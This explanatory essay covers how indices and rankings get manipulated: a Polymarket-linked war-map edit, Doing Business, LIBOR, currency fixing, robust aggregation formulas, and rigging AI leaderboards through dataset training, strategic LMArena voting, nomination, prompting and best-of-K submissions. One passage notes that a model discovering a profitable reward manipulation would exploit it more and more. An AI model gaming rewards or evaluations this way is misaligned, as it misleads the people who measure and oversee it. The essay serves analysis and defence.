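Someone at a desk can falsify an index that people compile. Besides its Myrnohrad contract for 30 November 2025, Polymarket had one that paid out if Russia captured the town by the middle of that month. Both relied on the map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington. On 15 November the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The advance vanished from the map after the mid-November contract resolved, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*.

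The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its map. The institute apologised and said the edit had disappeared before normal work began on 16 November. It named neither the editor nor any bet. Whoever made the edit must have had editing access, either as staff or as an intruder.

The two accounts give different times for the edit. 404 Media reports that the false advance was on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington. ISW dates the edit to the following night. The discrepancy matters because the evidence for a betting motive is mostly that the edit coincided with the contract. Neither account gives a figure for what the winning traders made.

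ISW now adds a note to the map while its staff are changing it, and replaces that note with another when the day's version is final. A contract could ignore any version that ISW hasn't marked as final. The contract with the 30 November deadline had no such test for errors.

People without editing access can sometimes tamper with a measurement by pressuring the person who reports it. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes. A journalist whose report settles a bet contributes to the index, probably without having agreed to do so.

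Pressure can also come from inside the administrator. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments advertised their ranks and some set targets for improving them, so moving a few places could matter a lot politically even if no contract depended on the rank. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the offices of the Bank's most senior leaders, so that China ranked 78th instead of 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital.

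WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when staff changed the Chinese data, rejected the findings about her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the report and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

Bank employees had reported the problem internally in 2020. The Bank suspended the report that August, published corrected rankings in December and ended the series the following year. China's inflated rank had stood for about three years. For the report's replacement, *Business Ready*, the Bank publishes detailed data and tools for recalculating the scores. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, but they still can't tell whether someone changed an answer before publication.

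### What happened with LIBOR

LIBOR had a different weakness because its contributors could gain or lose money depending on the result. At each bank, an employee called the submitter sent in the daily estimate, and traders could reach that colleague with a message. In September 2006, a Barclays trader in New York asked a submitter to keep the three-month rate at 5.39% for a few days because of a large position. Another trader wrote that the gain from each hundredth of a percentage point was about "a couple of million dollars".

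During the financial crisis, banks also had a motive to submit low rates to look healthier, because a high rate suggested that other banks considered the submitting bank a risky borrower. This distortion would have pushed many submissions down at once, whereas traders wanted the rate higher on some days and lower on others.

Outsiders found it hard to tell from the published rates whether banks were misreporting. In March 2008 the Bank for International Settlements wrote that the available data did not support claims of manipulation for profit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April that some banks might be understating their borrowing costs, but the International Monetary Fund concluded in October that dollar LIBOR still seemed accurate. Meanwhile, a Barclays employee had told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank wasn't posting an honest rate. The messages between traders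 and submitters later gave regulators much stronger evidence than the rates had.

#### Regulators and courts

The American and British fines were based on findings that banks had made false submissions and tried to manipulate the rate. The banks settled those cases. Prosecutors also charged individual traders and submitters, but most of the convictions they won have been overturned.

In the United States, all ten convictions have been overturned or vacated. An appeals court threw out two of them in 2022 because the prosecution hadn't proved that the submissions were false. In Britain, the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo in July 2025. The trial judges had told juries that a submission could not be genuine if the submitter considered the bank's trading interests at all. The Supreme Court held that whether a submission was genuine was a question of fact for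 the jury. By 2026, eight of the nine English convictions had been overturned.

The legal difficulty arose because banks submitted estimates of their borrowing rates to LIBOR, and more than one estimate could be defensible. Suppose a bank could borrow at anything from 5.38% to 5.41%, depending on the lender. A submitter who always picks the figure that suits the traders is biasing the index, but each submission may still be a rate at which the bank could have borrowed. A reading from a covered rain gauge is plainly false, whereas a court had to decide what counted as an honest LIBOR estimate before it could decide whether anyone had lied.

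The overturned convictions show that the prosecutions had not fairly established individual guilt. That is a separate question from whether the banks' LIBOR submissions were reliable enough to set payments on trillions of dollars of contracts.

The British government accepted a review by the regulator Martin Wheatley, who recommended that banks base submissions on real transactions, keep records of them, and have their individual submissions published only after three months. With the delay, a bank could no longer signal its health on the same day by submitting a low rate. Parliament also created a specific offence of making misleading statements to set a benchmark. A new administrator took over LIBOR in early 2014, and rates based on actual transactions eventually replaced it.

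### Why these indices were easy targets

Each index depended on a few inputs or a few people. One sensor decided the Paris bets, and one edit was enough to settle the Myrnohrad contract. *Doing Business* surveyed thousands of experts, but a small team handled the data before publication, so the size of the survey did little to prevent tampering.

Météo-France runs its sensor for weather records and air safety, and presumably protects it well enough for those purposes. When outsiders bet $1.4 million on the readings, the reward for tampering rises, but the agency gets no extra money to protect the sensor.

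The people who relied on the numbers had also acted on them before anyone corrected the errors. Polymarket paid out on both Paris spikes, insurers paid claims on the false rainfall, and LIBOR contracts settled on each day's published rate. Correcting the historical record later does not by itself recover the money.

### Defences

The most obvious protections are checking inputs against an independent source and delaying payment, but neither would have worked equally well in all five cases.

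| Case | Comparison with an independent source | Waiting a few days before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rain gauges | Difficult, because rain is patchy and several gauges were false | Little use unless someone inspects the gauges |
| Paris sensor | Effective, because no nearby station showed the spikes | Effective, because observers noticed quickly |
| War map | Probably effective, because the advance was invented | Effective, because the edit soon vanished |
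| LIBOR | Difficult, because nobody could observe a bank's true borrowing rate | Little use, because proof took years |
| *Doing Business* | Possible only with the original survey answers | Little use, because the correction took about three years |

#### Neighbouring instruments

Comparing nearby stations works well for temperature, which usually changes in a similar way across a city. A contract could require a review if the temperature at one station rises by more than 3°C in 15 minutes while no neighbouring station records a rise of 1°C or more. Both Paris spikes would have failed this test. A storm can soak one farm and miss the next, so rainfall needs looser limits to avoid delaying payments for genuine local weather. Those looser limits also let through more false readings.

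The same person must also be unable to tamper with the neighbouring gauges. In Colorado, the conspirators tampered with several gauges, so two gauges could have agreed and both been wrong.

#### Delayed settlement and provisional values

Delay only helps if someone checks the data in the meantime and the contract allows corrections. ISW helps with the second condition by telling users in its notes which version counts.

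Even then, a delay may not deter tampering when the stake is small relative to the payout. Suppose a $120 bet pays $21,600 if a false reading survives until settlement. If the delay gives the administrator a 90% chance of correcting the reading first, the bet still pays $2,160 on average, a profit of $2,040. Ignoring penalties and the cost of tampering, the bet would lose money on average only if the chance of correction exceeded 99.4%.

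Delaying rewards until the data are final is more important in AI training, where a mistaken reward is harder to undo. Once a false score has changed a model's parameters, correcting the score doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The developer would have to go back to a saved copy from before the error and train again. Delay avoids this but slows training.

#### Several sources

Polymarket's move to Le Bourget replaced one exposed sensor with another. Critics quoted by Ta Nea objected that the contracts still depended on a single provider. Requiring two stations to agree would have forced a cheat to tamper with both. But two weather websites that take their readings from the same airport sensor count as one source.

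Kalshi, a rival prediction market, has also switched sources, and from 14 August 2026 it settles some weather contracts, including New York's daily high, with data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, presents weather as much harder for insiders to exploit than other subjects, because people have so little control over it. The Paris case suggests a limit to this, since a gambler may still be able to heat a thermometer. Whether the new source is safer depends on how many separate instruments contribute to each figure and how the company checks them.

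The switch also makes the data source somewhat less independent. The Weather Company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts through its links. This gives it an interest in the betting business that the National Weather Service did not have, though no reason to favour a hot day over a cold one.

#### Penalties

Penalties can make up for weak checks if investigators catch enough people. The Colorado farmers paid about $6.6 million in total. If the restitution equalled what they had gained, a similar scheme would make $3.1 million if it succeeded and lose $3.5 million if it failed. Counting only money, it would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 47%. Prison also deters fraud, and the whistleblower's share gives people who know about a fraud a reason to report it.

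Penalizing tampering also requires knowing who did it. ANJ complained that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, and several of the winning Paris accounts were new. If an exchange identifies its customers and holds large winnings until the data are final, the winnings can be confiscated and the person responsible can be charged. The LIBOR cases show why the rules must also define a false input before anyone submits one. Courts were still arguing over what counted as an honest estimate more than a decade after the banks had paid their fines.

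## How the formula behind an index sets the cost of manipulation

The Paris weather bets depended on a single thermometer, so a cheat had only one instrument to tamper with. Most indices combine many inputs, and the formula that combines them determines how many inputs an optimiser has to move, and how far. Manipulation is profitable if, for some distortion Δ of the index,

reward gained from Δ > least cost of producing Δ.

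The link rule and the contract's size determine the left side, and the right side depends on the formula and the cost of moving each input.

Manipulation can cost far less than it gains. Hernando-Veciana (2026), in *From Means to Medians*, gives the example of Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading and lending service. A trader spent $10 million inflating the price that the service used to value a token he had put up as collateral. He then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million and defaulted. According to one estimate, 41 attacks of this kind cost automated financial services $403.2 million in 2022.

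### Mean against median

Suppose an index combines five inputs, all at 50. The example contract pays 10 for each index point between 50 and 60, so raising the index to 52 is worth 20.

Suppose an index has five inputs, each at 50, and the target is 52. If the index is the mean, the inputs have to rise by 10 points in total, which the optimiser can do by moving one input from 50 to 60. If the index is the median (the middle value), changing one input by any amount has no effect. The optimiser has to raise three inputs to 52, a total of 6 points.

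Suppose changing an input has a fixed cost of *k*, plus *c* for each point it moves. The minimum cost of an attack is then *k* + 10*c* for the mean and 3*k* + 6*c* for the median.

| Cost per point, *c* | Fixed cost per input, *k* | Cost of moving the mean | Cost of moving the median | Which attack earns more than it costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 18 | Only the attack on the median |
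| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Both |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 24 | Only the attack on the mean |

If the cost of each move depends only on its size, the median is cheaper to move than the mean. The mean becomes cheaper once the fixed cost is more than twice the cost per point.

This threshold depends on how far the optimiser wants to move the index. For a distortion of Δ, the mean is cheaper to distort than the median only if *k* is greater than Δ × *c*. In the last row of the table, earning the full reward of 100 requires raising the index by 10, which costs 56 with the mean and 48 with the median. So a median can make a gain of 20 unprofitable but leave a gain of 100 profitable. The contract's designer should check the largest distortion that the link rule rewards as well as the small ones.

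Tampering with an instrument usually takes the same effort however large the distortion. Covering a rain gauge takes one trip, whether it hides 5 mm of rain or 50 mm, but covering a second gauge takes another trip. Using the median of several gauges therefore makes sense, because someone would have to tamper with more than one to move it far. Distorting a market price usually costs more the larger the distortion, because the trader has to keep buying at worse and worse prices.

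### The general result

Hernando-Veciana studies the same choice when the number of prices is large. He looks for the formula that makes the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. He compares only formulas that, like the mean and the median, give the central value whenever the prices are symmetric around it.

The mean is best if there are no fixed costs and each further point costs at least as much as the one before. The median is best if there are only fixed costs.

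The proof for the mean assumes that costs rise with distance, so the cheapest way to raise the mean by 2 is to raise every price by 2. This also raises the result of every other formula in the comparison by 2, so none of them can be more expensive to attack than the mean. Some are cheaper, such as the median, which an optimiser can raise by moving only about half of the prices. The proof for the median uses the same idea. Many attacks on it are equally cheap, and one of them leaves the prices symmetric around the new value, so it moves the results of all the other formulas too.

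If both kinds of cost matter, the best formula is often a trimmed mean, which drops the same share τ of prices from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. When all the prices start at the same value, the best share is

τ = ½ × (1 − *c*′(2Δ)/*c̄*(2Δ)).

Here *c*′(2Δ) is the marginal cost of moving a price by 2Δ, and *c̄*(2Δ) is the average cost per point of that move, including the fixed cost. A higher fixed cost raises the average and so requires more trimming, which brings the formula closer to the median.

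Suppose an index has 100 identical prices, and moving one of them by d points costs 48 + d². The optimiser wants to raise the index by 2 points. For a price that moves by 4 points, the marginal cost is 8 per point and the average cost is (48 + 16)/4 = 16 per point. The share of prices to keep is the ratio of marginal to average cost, which is one half. The administrator should therefore trim a quarter of the prices from each end (τ = 1/4) and average the middle half.

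| Formula | Cheapest attack | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Raise 51 prices by 2 each | About 2,650 |
| Mean | Raise 29 prices by about 6.9 each | About 2,770 |
| Mean of the middle half | Raise 50 prices by 4 each | 3,200 |

Trimming makes the attack about 15% more expensive than it is with the plain mean, which is a modest gain. If the fixed cost here were 16 or less, no trimmed mean would do better than the plain mean.

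Hernando-Veciana uses the result to explain why traditional financial benchmarks tend to be means while cryptocurrency services tend to use medians. In traditional markets, manipulation takes sustained trading, which costs more the further the price has to move. On a blockchain, a trader can borrow and repay a "flash loan" within a single transaction, so a large distortion may cost little more than a small one. But for each price they distort, they may have to pay heavily to get their transaction processed at the right moment.

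Inputs that are harder to manipulate should count for more. Suppose tampering has only a fixed cost, which is three times as high at a guarded airport station as at a gauge in an open field. The best formula is then a weighted median in which the airport reading counts three times.

To use these results, an administrator has to know roughly what manipulation costs and how large a distortion to expect. The best amount of trimming depends on Δ, and different optimisers will aim for different distortions. The theory also ranks formulas only by how well they resist manipulation, not by how accurate they are when nobody is cheating.

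### Weighting trades by size

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, bring accuracy into the problem. Their administrator sees the price *X* and size *s* of each of *n* trades and publishes a weighted sum,

*Ŷ* = *f*(*s*₁)*X*₁ + ... + *f*(*s*ₙ)*X*ₙ.

She chooses the weights *f* to minimise the average of (*Y* − *Ŷ*)², where *Y* is the true market value. The error comes from both manipulated trades and price noise unrelated to manipulation. The weights must add up to one on average, so that the index is neither too high nor too low overall.

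If nobody cheated, equal weights would be best, because the model assumes that a small honest trade is as informative as a large one. But equal weights would let a trader move the index with a tiny trade at a price far from the market's. Oil traders reportedly did this to a price published by Platts, a commodity price reporting firm, by offering to sell a small amount at a loss and then buying shiploads at the lower published price.

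A trader who gains *R* for each unit that the index moves earns *R* × *f*(*s*) × *z* by distorting the price of a trade of size *s* by *z*, where *f*(*s*) is the weight the index gives a trade of that size. The distortion costs him γ × *s* × *z*, where γ is the cost per unit of size and distortion. He therefore manipulates if he can find a trade size for which *R* × *f*(*s*) is greater than γ × *s*. Because small trades cost little to distort, the index must give them little weight to deter manipulation.

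Suppose ten traders each make a $1 million trade, and the index weights trades by size. One of them buys at a price 1% too high, which costs him $10,000 and raises the index by 0.1%. If he also holds contracts worth $30 million that follow the index, he gains $30,000 on them. With contracts worth $5 million, he would gain only $5,000 and lose money overall. He would break even with contracts worth $10 million, the total amount traded.

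In the model, an administrator can therefore prevent all manipulation only if no trader's position is larger than γ times the expected volume of trading behind the index. LIBOR fell far short of this condition because a huge volume of contracts was linked to it and few real loans were behind it.

Preventing all manipulation, even where possible, may not produce the most accurate index, because it can require giving too little weight to honest small trades. The best weights rise in proportion to trade size for small trades and then level off. If they kept rising, the traders with the most to gain would make very large manipulated trades, which would dominate the index.

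Duffie and Dworczak compare three ways of weighting ten trades in a numerical example.

| Weight given to a trade | Chance that a trader manipulates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible curve | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional to size up to a limit, then constant | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional to size throughout | 7% | 0.190 |

The most accurate index is also the one that traders manipulate most often. An administrator who wants a good estimate of the market price might accept that, but using that index to train AI would be dangerous because a model that discovers a profitable manipulation will probably use it more and more often.

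The simple rule in the second row performs nearly as well as the ideal curve. But under both rules, weight stops rising with size at some point, so a trader can split a large trade into several smaller ones and get more total weight for the same money. If the administrator can't detect this, the best choice is to weight trades in proportion to size, which removes the advantage of splitting. This gives the volume-weighted average price, which exchanges already use to settle many futures contracts.

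These conclusions assume that the administrator can't fine anyone and can't give a trade less weight because its price looks odd, which rules out medians and trimmed means. They also assume that the traders don't collude and that they are equally likely to want the index higher or lower. Because of that last assumption, manipulation makes the index noisier without pushing it in one direction overall. The assumption would have failed for LIBOR during the financial crisis, when many banks had the same motive to submit low rates.

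### The 60-second currency window

Traders in the currency market colluded. The WM/Reuters rates are published exchange rates that investment funds use to value their holdings and settle large currency orders. The main rates were based on trades within 30 seconds of 4 p.m. in London, according to *How to make financial benchmarks more robust*, a World Economic Forum article in which Duffie and Dworczak summarise their model.

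A bank often agreed in advance to trade with a client at the 4 p.m. rate, whatever it turned out to be. If the client wanted to buy euros, the bank's dealer could buy some early and then push the rate up during the window. The client would pay the higher rate for all the euros, including those the dealer had bought for less.

A short window makes manipulation much easier. Suppose the index is a volume-weighted average, other traders exchange €1 billion a minute, and a dealer buys €250 million at a price 0.05% too high.

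| Length of window | Other trading | Dealer's share of volume | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | €1 billion | 20% | 0.010% |
| 5 minutes | €5 billion | 4.8% | 0.0024% |

The dealer would need to buy €1.25 billion at the inflated price to have the same effect over five minutes. Trades outside the window don't directly affect the index, so anyone who wants to move it will concentrate their orders within the window.

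Dealers at rival banks shared details of their clients' orders in private chatrooms, one of which they called "The Cartel". When several banks had orders in the same direction, the dealers could execute them together and account for a larger share of the trading in those 60 seconds. Bloomberg News reported the practice in June 2013, and American, British and Swiss authorities later fined seven banks a total of about $10 billion.

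The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommended a longer window, and by May 2015 the calculation used five minutes of trading. The longer window makes manipulation more expensive, but a large enough group can still do it by combining its orders. It also adds some basis risk for a fund that wants the price at exactly 4 p.m.

### Datasets as voters

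Many AI leaderboards combine results from dozens of test datasets, so a developer can manipulate the ranking by training a model on some of them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as rigging an election in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* Each dataset is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to put one model first. They calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to reach first place.

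They compare four rules:

- The mean rule averages each model's scores.
- The median rule uses each model's middle score.
- The mean win rate is the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset.
- Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat every other model on at least half of the datasets.

They applied these rules to published scores on two test suites. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with scores for 22 models. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks, with scores for 4,507 models on 24 tasks. The table gives the number of datasets the median model needs.

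| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because even a huge improvement on one task counts only as beating the other models on that task. Suppose a leaderboard averages raw scores over ten tasks, and the leader averages 70% while another model averages 60%. The second model is 100 points behind in total. If it scored 40% on two of the tasks, training on those two could gain it up to 120 points, enough to take the lead. Now suppose the leaderboard uses mean win rate, and the leader beats 90% of the other models on each task while the second model beats 50%. Their win rates, summed over the ten tasks, differ by 4. Training on a task closes at most 0.5 of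 that gap, so the developer has to train on eight tasks to catch up.

The cost of manipulation here is a fixed amount per dataset, so by Hernando-Veciana's result the median should be harder to manipulate than the mean. It is on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard the median is slightly easier to manipulate. One likely reason is that a test score can't go above 100%. A single price can be raised far enough to lift the whole average, but a developer soon reaches that limit on one dataset and has to manipulate another.

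The typical model is far from first place, so these figures are less informative about models that are already close. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place under the mean rule by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate. With 22 models, 5% is a single model, which must be the existing leader. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share was lowest under pairwise majority, at 0.33%, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and about 1% under the other two rules. Mean win rate is therefore not always the best protection against a strong contender.

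Gordienko and colleagues trained no models for this, and instead assumed that a model scores 100% on any dataset it trains on and gets no worse at the others. This assumption makes rigging look easier than it is. They also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little practical protection, because ordinary optimisation software found exact answers for both suites.

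A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, so adding or removing a competitor can change the order of the rest. Partly for this reason, Stanford's HELM benchmark used mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Under pairwise majority, other models don't affect the comparison between any two, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

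### Rankings from human votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a skill θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

Two models with equal skill each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and if their skills differ by 1.1, the stronger one has a 75% chance. A program finds the set of skills that makes the recorded votes most likely. It estimates all the skills together, so a vote between two models can change the score of a third.

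When every pair of models is compared equally often, this method ranks models by their total wins. It is then equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether three known weaknesses of the Borda count also affect AI rankings, using a published set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models.

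#### Strategic voting

A supporter of model A can vote for A whenever it appears and for the worse of the two models when it doesn't. Votes for the worse model lower the better one's score, which can help A overtake it. With extra votes equal to about 10% of the total, this rule raised models by up to 15 places and put 15 models into the top five. A slower method, which recalculates the scores before each vote, raised models by up to 20 places. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

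The voter has to recognise A without seeing its name. For models that anyone can download, Fleisig and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to have written a given answer, and identified the right model more than 80% of the time. For models available only through a company's service, they compared the answer with a fresh one from each candidate, which worked roughly 40% to 50% of the time.

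#### Strategic nomination

Someone can also raise model A's score by submitting a model that loses badly to A but does better against A's rival.

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| B | 55 | – | 60 | 115 |
| C | 10 | 40 | – | 50 |

Without C, B beats A by 55 votes to 45. When C joins, A takes first place, although no one has changed their mind about A and B. (Testing many variants of one's own model and publishing only the best is a different trick.)

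In the LMArena data, adding ten copies of the model that helped the target most raised most targets by between one and seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

An administrator can have a similar effect without meaning to by removing a model. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes, which changed the positions of 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

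#### Strategic prompting

A supporter can vote honestly and still help A by asking only the kind of question that A is good at. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues added as many as 10,000 votes in the language where it ranked highest. Hungarian prompts moved reka-core from 33rd place to 18th, and Croatian prompts moved a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, worked almost as well, raising models by up to 14 places.

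Combining nomination with prompting raised one model by 45 places, the largest gain in the study, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places. The easiest models to move were usually just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

#### How many votes it takes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three of the 57,477 votes, deleting five or adding nine would be enough to change which model comes first. These counts understate the difficulty of a real attack, because an outsider can't reverse or delete stored votes, or choose which two models appear. The counts do show that the top two models were practically tied. Moving a model past a whole group of competitors takes far more votes, which is why Fleisig and colleagues needed thousands.

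The number of votes needed to manipulate a ranking also grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Moving a model two or three places took 2,000 votes in a smaller set of votes, but would take about 100,000 in LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million. Smaller rankings for coding and search have closer to 100,000 votes in total and are much easier to manipulate.

Neither team attacked the live rankings. Fleisig and colleagues refrained for ethical reasons, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues worked with stored votes. The results therefore don't show how much manipulation LMArena's existing defences, such as bot detection, would stop.

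#### Defences

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic voting by requiring voters to log in and looking for accounts whose votes consistently help one model. A site can also stop people from viewing many pairs of answers and voting only when their favourite appears. These measures add a fixed amount of effort for each false voter. They work less well if a large group shares the work or if each member votes honestly most of the time.

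The simplest defence against nomination is to limit how many similar models anyone can submit. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It follows a version of the Borda count that awards 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, so that extra candidates near the bottom matter less. Nauru elects its parliament this way, and political scientists have found that strategic nomination is far less effective there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. On the LMArena data, the new formula cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the formula mainly prevents extreme jumps.

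An administrator can counter strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving every group the same weight, so that submitting many Hungarian prompts doesn't give Hungarian more weight. But this can make strategic voting easier. Suppose 100,000 votes are spread across 40 equally weighted languages, and one language has only 20 of them. Each of those 20 votes then carries 1/800 of the total weight, compared with 1/100,000 if all votes counted equally. The administrator would need to set a minimum number of votes per group or merge the small groups.

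A leaderboard can also report close models as tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their tests with a stricter standard, under which one model counts as ahead of another only if the margins of error around their scores don't overlap. Changing the order then took about 13 times as many altered votes on average. In the Arena data, reversing a single vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but giving the lower one a clear lead required reversing 12. A laboratory that uses leaderboard rank to choose between its models could apply the same standard.

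## Choosing the index and submitting many times

An optimiser can raise its reward without changing any number in the index. It can pick an index that is easy to beat, switch to another after seeing the results, or enter many times and report only its best score. Checks for tampered instruments or false trades won't catch these methods, because all the inputs are genuine.

### Funds that choose their own benchmark

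American mutual funds must compare their past returns with a broad market index, but each fund chooses the index. The company that runs a fund usually charges a percentage of the fund's assets, so it earns more when a flattering comparison attracts investors.

Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that did not match how they invested. He counted a mismatch if the research firm Morningstar usually put the fund in a different style from its index (for example, small companies instead of large ones) and the fund's returns followed an index of that other style more closely. Investors put more money into funds that beat their declared index, even after Sensoy controlled for performance measures that fitted the funds better.

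In *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2017) recorded a discrepancy if the shares a fund held overlapped more with another index than with its declared one, and the two indices differed by more than 60% of their portfolios. In an average month, 26% of funds had a discrepancy. Their declared indices returned about 1.5 percentage points a year less than the best-matching ones, mostly because the declared indices carried less risk.

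In a 2019 draft, the average fund with a discrepancy beat its declared index by 0.66 points a year and trailed the best-matching one by 0.84. Swedroe (2022), in *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance*, gives the published figures as 0.17 ahead and 1.26 behind. Overstating performance by one point attracted as much money as a true improvement of 0.54 points.

When Cremers and colleagues applied the two methods to the same data, the methods agreed on only about 22% of the funds that at least one of them flagged. Mismatched benchmarks are clearly common, but neither method is a safe basis for accusing a particular fund.

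#### Changing the benchmark afterwards

A fund can also replace its index and compare its past returns with the new one. The US rule requires the fund to show the previous index for only one year after the change. For *Moving the Goalposts*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected funds' declared benchmarks by hand from their prospectuses. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, they report that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmarks at least once between 2006 and 2018.

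| Period before the change | How much lower the added index's return was than the existing index's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.83% |
| 5 years | 2.39% |
| 10 years | 4.81% |

Suppose a fund trails its index by 3 percentage points over ten years, then switches to an index that returned 4.81 points less than the old one over the same period. Once the prospectus drops the old index, the fund will appear to have beaten its index by 1.81 points, even though its investors' returns haven't changed.

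In the five years after switching their benchmark index, funds attracted $70 million more than funds that hadn't switched. At a 1% annual fee, that would bring in $700,000 a year, for little more than the cost of editing a prospectus. The switches weren't randomly assigned, so some of the money may have been due to other things the funds did at the time, such as a new sales campaign. Better performance doesn't explain it, though, because Mullally and Rossi found that these funds continued to underperform their peers.

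The funds most likely to switch charged high fees, sold through brokers, earned poor returns and were losing investors, which suggests that many switches were deliberate. Bond funds show a similar pattern. *Credit Where It's Not Due* finds that active bond funds beat their declared benchmarks by 3% over 36 months, and that the choice of benchmark explains all of this outperformance.

However, some benchmark changes make the comparison fairer. Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that the share of assets in funds with mismatched benchmarks fell from 45% in 2008 to 27% in 2020, mainly because specialised funds had adopted indices that fitted their style. They attribute these changes to competition and better-informed investors, among other pressures. A ban on all benchmark changes would also have prevented these corrections.

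### The best of K equally good submissions

Reporting the best of several noisy scores raises the expected result even if all the submissions are equally good. Suppose a laboratory submits *K* models with the same true score μ, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The measured scores are μ + σ*Z*₁, ..., μ + σ*Z*ₖ, where each *Z* is a standard normal draw. The average of the highest score is

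μ + σ × *m*(*K*), where *m*(*K*) is the average of the largest of *K* standard normal draws.

All *K* draws fall below *z* with probability Φ(*z*)ᴷ, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single draw does. This gives the distribution of the largest draw, and *m*(*K*) is its mean.

| Submissions, *K* | *m*(*K*) | Expected gain if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
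| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

The first few extra submissions add the most. Going from one to three gains 4.2 points, while going from 50 to 100 gains only 1.3.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the gain for 27 submissions to Chatbot Arena, the vote-based leaderboard now called Arena. Messing repeatedly resampled 4,676 stored matches, a median of 163 per model, then projected the results to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard. He also estimated what would happen if AI judges replaced the voters.

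| Who judges the answers | Gain at 163 votes per model | Gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three AI judges with five prompts each | 32 points | 7 points |

Since *m*(27) is 2.00, the human figures imply a σ of about 22.5 points with few votes and 5 with many. This fits how random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4% of votes, but 10 points can still decide which of two close models ranks higher.

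A single AI judge is easier to exploit because some of its errors don't average out. If the judge favours one variant's style of answer, it will do so in match after match, and running more matches only measures that bias more precisely. Messing finds that combining several judges and prompts removes most of this advantage.

Developers can also get a lucky score without submitting anything, by running a test themselves with many prompts and scoring settings and publishing the best result. Messing cites earlier research which found that prompt formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

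### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

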